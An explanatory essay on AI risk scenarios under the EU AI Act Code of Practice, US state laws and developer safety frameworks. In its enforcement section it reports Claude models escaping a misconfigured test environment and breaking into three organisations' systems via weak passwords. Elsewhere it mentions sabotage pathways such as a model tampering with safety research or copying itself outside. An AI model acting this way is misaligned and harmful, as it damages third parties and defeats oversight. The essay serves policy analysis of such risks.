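A study can exaggerate every chain in it and still understate the total, so an analyst should check the total separately from the chains. This is easy when there are records. If the hospital's three chains add up to 6 late treatments a year and its records show 25, the study accounts for at most about a quarter of them. The hospital can then read the charts of 20 of these patients. If only 5 cases follow one of the three chains, the study is missing routes to late treatment. If 18 do, the study has the right chains but their probabilities are too low.

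Without records, the analyst can vary how the experts are questioned. Half of a panel could judge the argument in three steps and the other half in six. If the six-step group gives a much lower total, the number of steps is probably affecting the answer. The analyst could also ask for the total directly, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for epidemics, and compare it with the sum of the chains. If the direct estimate is much higher, the experts should try to name the routes that make up the difference, and the analyst should add those to the study. If they can't name any, they may know something they can't put into words, or they may just be worried.

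The detail of *AI 2027* may lead readers to overestimate the risk, while the arithmetic in Carlsmith's report tends to push its estimate down. But Carlsmith thought his estimate might also be too high, because predictions this specific usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. Better arithmetic can't correct for the second problem, but estimates from people outside his circle would help.

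## What do laws and AI developers require of risk scenarios?

In the European Union (EU), the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess how those models could cause large-scale harm. Most of these developers have agreed to write risk scenarios as part of this assessment by signing the *Code of Practice* (2025) from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Code is voluntary and describes one way to comply with the Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, have to show compliance in another way.

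### The Code's five steps

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only AI models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models. The independent experts who drafted it assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. A company works through these steps before it releases a model:

| Measure | What the company does | What it can decide for itself |
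|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Lists the systemic risks of the model | Which risks to add to four compulsory ones |
| 2.2 | Writes scenarios for each risk | How many to write, and in how much detail |
| 3.3 | Models the pathways from the AI model to the harm | Which "state-of-the-art" method to use |
| 3.4 | Estimates the probability and severity of the harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| 4.1 | Decides whether the risks are acceptable | Where to set the limits |

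Between writing the scenarios and modelling them, the company tests the AI model and gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert opinions. It can repeat steps as it learns more.

The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company looks for other risks by starting from broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and going through a long list of possible sources. These sources match the risk determinants quite well. They include the model's abilities and tendencies (hazard), its number of users (exposure), the vulnerability of the social environment, and the level of human oversight (response).

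Measure 2.2 is one sentence long and requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate". The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise". "Criminals use the model to black out a city" would probably qualify, although it omits every step between the model and the blackout. The company has to add those steps under Measure 3.3. This order makes sense because it lets a company write many short scenarios first and then develop them. But a route to harm that nobody wrote down under Measure 2.2 is unlikely to appear later.

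Under Measure 3.4, a company can express its estimate as a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a risk matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high". The procedure that decides whether a company may release a model therefore still has the weaknesses of risk matrices.

Measure 4.1 has a bigger gap. For the four compulsory risks, the company defines levels of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached, but it does not have to add risk estimates to these levels. It could therefore model the whole causal chain, estimate its probability, and still base its decision mainly on a test score.

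A limit based on capability is easier to enforce than one based on the probability of catastrophe, because testers can measure a capability, while the probability rests largely on expert opinion. The company must also explain why its levels keep the risk acceptable, take the earlier analysis into account, and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something. So the scenarios can affect the decision, but only if someone at the company or the AI Office insists on a good explanation.

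### What "state of the art" leaves open

The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which is what the companies themselves accept as best. Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is. One company might run a simulation with expert estimates for every step, while another writes three careful pages and concludes that the risk is "moderate". Because the Code allows verbal estimates, the AI Office would struggle to show that the second company had broken its commitment by leaving out numbers.

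Prescribing one method would have been worse, because the field is young and the method could soon have been out of date. The drafters instead recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. In the meantime, a company must record why it chose its methods and show the record to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could compare these records to learn which companies do noticeably less than the others.

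### When scenarios change a company's workload

A company's choice of scenarios also affects how it tests the model, because its testers must be at least as good as the scenario's attackers at getting the model to perform. A few days of clever prompting may be enough if the attacker is an amateur sending fraudulent emails, but for a criminal group with programmers and money, the testers may have to connect the model to hacking tools and train it further.

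A company can skip outside testing and the public summary if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant tests, and the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario. A company that fails to think of a new scenario can therefore have less to do than one that thinks of it. The word "reasonably" limits this, but the AI Office would have to think of the missing scenario itself before it could object.

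After a serious incident, the company must report the chain of events that led to it. The first report is due within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A later report must explain the causes, including any safeguards that failed. The AI Office can then check whether the company's scenarios included anything similar.

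### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, request access to a model to test it, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when those aren't enough.

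The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One was about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

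This work soon came to include the break-in at Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude models. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

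KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had misconfigured a simulated environment and given Claude real internet access. Claude then got into three organisations' systems with fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A company that defines its limits by advanced hacking ability could easily miss this chain, because it starts with a person's mistake and the attack needs little skill.

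Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The AI Act may not apply, because it has exemptions for research and these models escaped during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applied, the Act would not require a company to write scenarios about its own laboratory, where the most alarming incidents of 2026 began. A company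 that signed the Code would still have promised to assess risks during development.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which are tools with a particular purpose. Legislators kept a list of high-risk fields instead of adopting Novelli and colleagues' proposal to classify systems by scenario. The list includes access to public assistance and parts of criminal justice, so the city's housing system would be high-risk.

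Under Article 9, the company that supplies such a system must identify its "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. The company must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse, consider any risks it discovers after the sale, and reduce all of these until the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9 doesn't mention scenarios, but it is hard to argue about whether a risk was foreseeable without describing how the harm would happen. For example, the maker of a sepsis tool could hardly claim that a hospital admitting a new kind of patient was unforeseeable, though it would have a better case for saying so about the intruder who changes patients' recorded temperatures.

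The duty covers only risks that the supplier can reduce through the system's design or the information it gives customers. The supplier can't control whether a night shift has enough nurses, for example. For systems in the listed fields, the Act partly fills this gap by requiring public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. A city would have to describe who its housing system affects, how it could harm them, and who oversees it.

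#### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system in a listed field isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The supplier makes this judgment itself and must document it. A system in a listed field that profiles people is always high-risk, so the housing system could not use the exemption.

A supplier could probably claim the exemption for a program that sorts the applicants' letters into folders. But suppose the program files a family's proof of income in the wrong folder, the caseworker sees an incomplete application, and the city refuses it. The family loses its support even though the program's task was narrow. A supplier that claims the exemption should therefore write out at least one such chain of events and show where somebody would catch the mistake.

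#### Tools that predict reoffending

Article 5 bans the use of AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. Tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending, and don't rely solely on profiling, are legal but high-risk.

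So a tool that scored defendants only by age, postcode and personality would be illegal. One that also used verified facts about past crimes might be allowed, even if both produced the same number of wrong scores. There is good reason for the distinction, because it protects people from being punished for what they are like instead of what they did. But it is a poor guide to how many people a court would wrongly detain, which depends heavily on lawyers and on the rules for using the scores, as the three courts with identical software showed.

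#### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would probably include a sepsis tool sold as a medical device. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the authorities began enforcing them in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

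The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on risk management, known as prEN 18228. They could not just copy the existing international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, because it treats risk mainly as a threat to an organisation's objectives. If the city's objective were to process applications quickly, a system that wrongly refused applications from one district could still meet it. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching rules, so the standard's treatment of causal chains may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 9.

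### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. They must explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they use outside assessors, and how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model. The law doesn't require scenarios or probabilities.

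SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or evading control. If criminals used a model in 30 unconnected attacks that each caused $50 million of damage, the attacks would not meet the damage threshold, even though the total would be $1.5 billion, because each is a separate incident. The definition also excludes harms that accumulate without a starting event.

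New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it follows California's approach closely, so a developer can use much the same assessment in both states.

### What four developers publish

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has five criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely: the harm must be "plausible", "measurable", "severe", "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm, and "net new" means that the harm was not already achievable without advanced AI. Meta's 2025 framework has nearly the same list, but omits "measurable" and instead requires at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate.

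These criteria keep the list short, but some of them exclude scenarios for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. A severe harm can be hard to measure, for example. The last criterion also excludes slow harms that people could in principle reverse, like the nurses' loss of skill. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025, whereas manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess.

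For its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. It publishes these capability levels but little of its reasoning about the paths.

Anthropic's current policy, adopted in February 2026, commits it to regular risk reports that explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In 2025 it published a trial version about the risk that its own model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic examined several pathways, such as a model tampering with safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and argued that each was unlikely.

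| Document | Full chain published? | Barriers named? | Likelihood stated? | Scenarios compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No, short descriptions of threats | Yes, as lists of safeguards | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 sabotage report | Largely, in prose | Yes, for each pathway | In words ("very low") | Discussed one by one, not ranked |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | No, mainly the capability needed | In general terms | No | No |
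| Meta, 2025 framework | In outline | In general terms | No | No |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a framework states rules in advance while a risk report applies them to a particular model. All four companies also publish test results and safeguards with their models. But readers of the three frameworks can't tell whether a company thinks its worst cyber scenario is ten times as likely as its worst biological one or a tenth as likely. Anthropic's "very low" is an improvement, although it may mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another.

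### Scenarios in safety cases

A company that wants to show that a model is safe enough can structure its safety case around the causal chains. If its main claim is that releasing the model won't help criminals black out a region, it can split this into one smaller claim for each scenario. For the scenario that begins with a fraudulent email, it could argue that the model can't write convincing messages, that the company would detect and block criminals who tried to use the model to write them, or that power companies' defences would stop the attack later.

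For every scenario, the company must show that at least one step in the chain reliably fails. Even if it proves that the emails won't work, its main claim is unsupported if it has never considered flaws in the power company's software. The hardest part of the safety case is therefore usually the claim that the list of scenarios is complete enough, which no test of the model can prove.

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. Whoever makes the argument starts with risk scenarios, identifies the tasks an attacker would need help with, and chooses tests that stand in for those tasks. Poor results support the claim, provided that the tests are no harder than the real tasks and the model performed as well as it could.

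The report a company sends to the AI Office under the Code has much in common with a safety case. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and compare how risky the model is with its safeguards in place and when testers draw out its full abilities. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the fraudulent email, one such condition might be that power companies' filters no longer recognise most of the messages the model writes. If criminals found a way past the filters, the company would have to update its report even if the model had not changed. A near miss can also trigger an update.

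### Who should read the scenarios?

Under the Code, the AI Office gets the company's full report, including its risk models and estimates, while the public gets at most a summary with high-level results. Companies can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers in California can also redact their documents, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

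Secrecy is sometimes justified. A complete chain for a biological attack, with evidence for each step, would be close to a plan, and an attacker could use a list of barriers to see what to avoid. But outsiders can correct an error only if they can see it, as with the control-rod calculation in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. For the email scenario, a company could publish the steps, the barriers and a rough probability, show the test results to vetted researchers, and give the most effective messages only to the regulator. For a biological scenario, it might publish little more than the first and last steps. Hardly anything about the housing system needs hiding, so the city should publish the whole chain to help applicants recognise it.

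### Who should write them?

Developers know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model performed in recent tests. They also have a reason to prefer scenarios that end well, because a worrying one can delay a product. Outside testing only partly reduces this problem. The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model, but nobody outside the company has to write its scenarios or check them for omissions. A company that can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search may proceed without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

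The AI Office has begun to build its own expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for outside help, with separate contracts for the four compulsory risks and for "sociotechnical" ones. A copy of the tender text, the European Commission's *artificial intelligence act*, lists tasks that include running workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and developing tests that only the Commission can see. Private tests are useful because a company can't train its model to pass them.

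A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its members include SecureBio and SaferAI (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI also develops one of the main quantitative methods, and its staff co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, so the people advising the regulator partly overlap with those proposing what the state of the art should be. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a reason to have somebody else review the results.

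Regulators also have limits. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office added 38 people when enforcement began. The Code's drafters wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit alone. If every company relied on one official list, they could all miss the same danger, much as British planners missed one by concentrating on influenza.

It would probably be best for the AI Office and the companies to share the work of writing scenarios. The AI Office could write a small common set that every company would have to assess in the same way, so that their estimates could be compared. Each company would add scenarios specific to its own models and laboratories, and independent reviewers with access to the full text would look for scenarios that both the company and the AI Office had missed. When an incident occurs that is on neither list, such as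 a test environment that turns out to be connected to the internet, the AI Office could add it to the common set.
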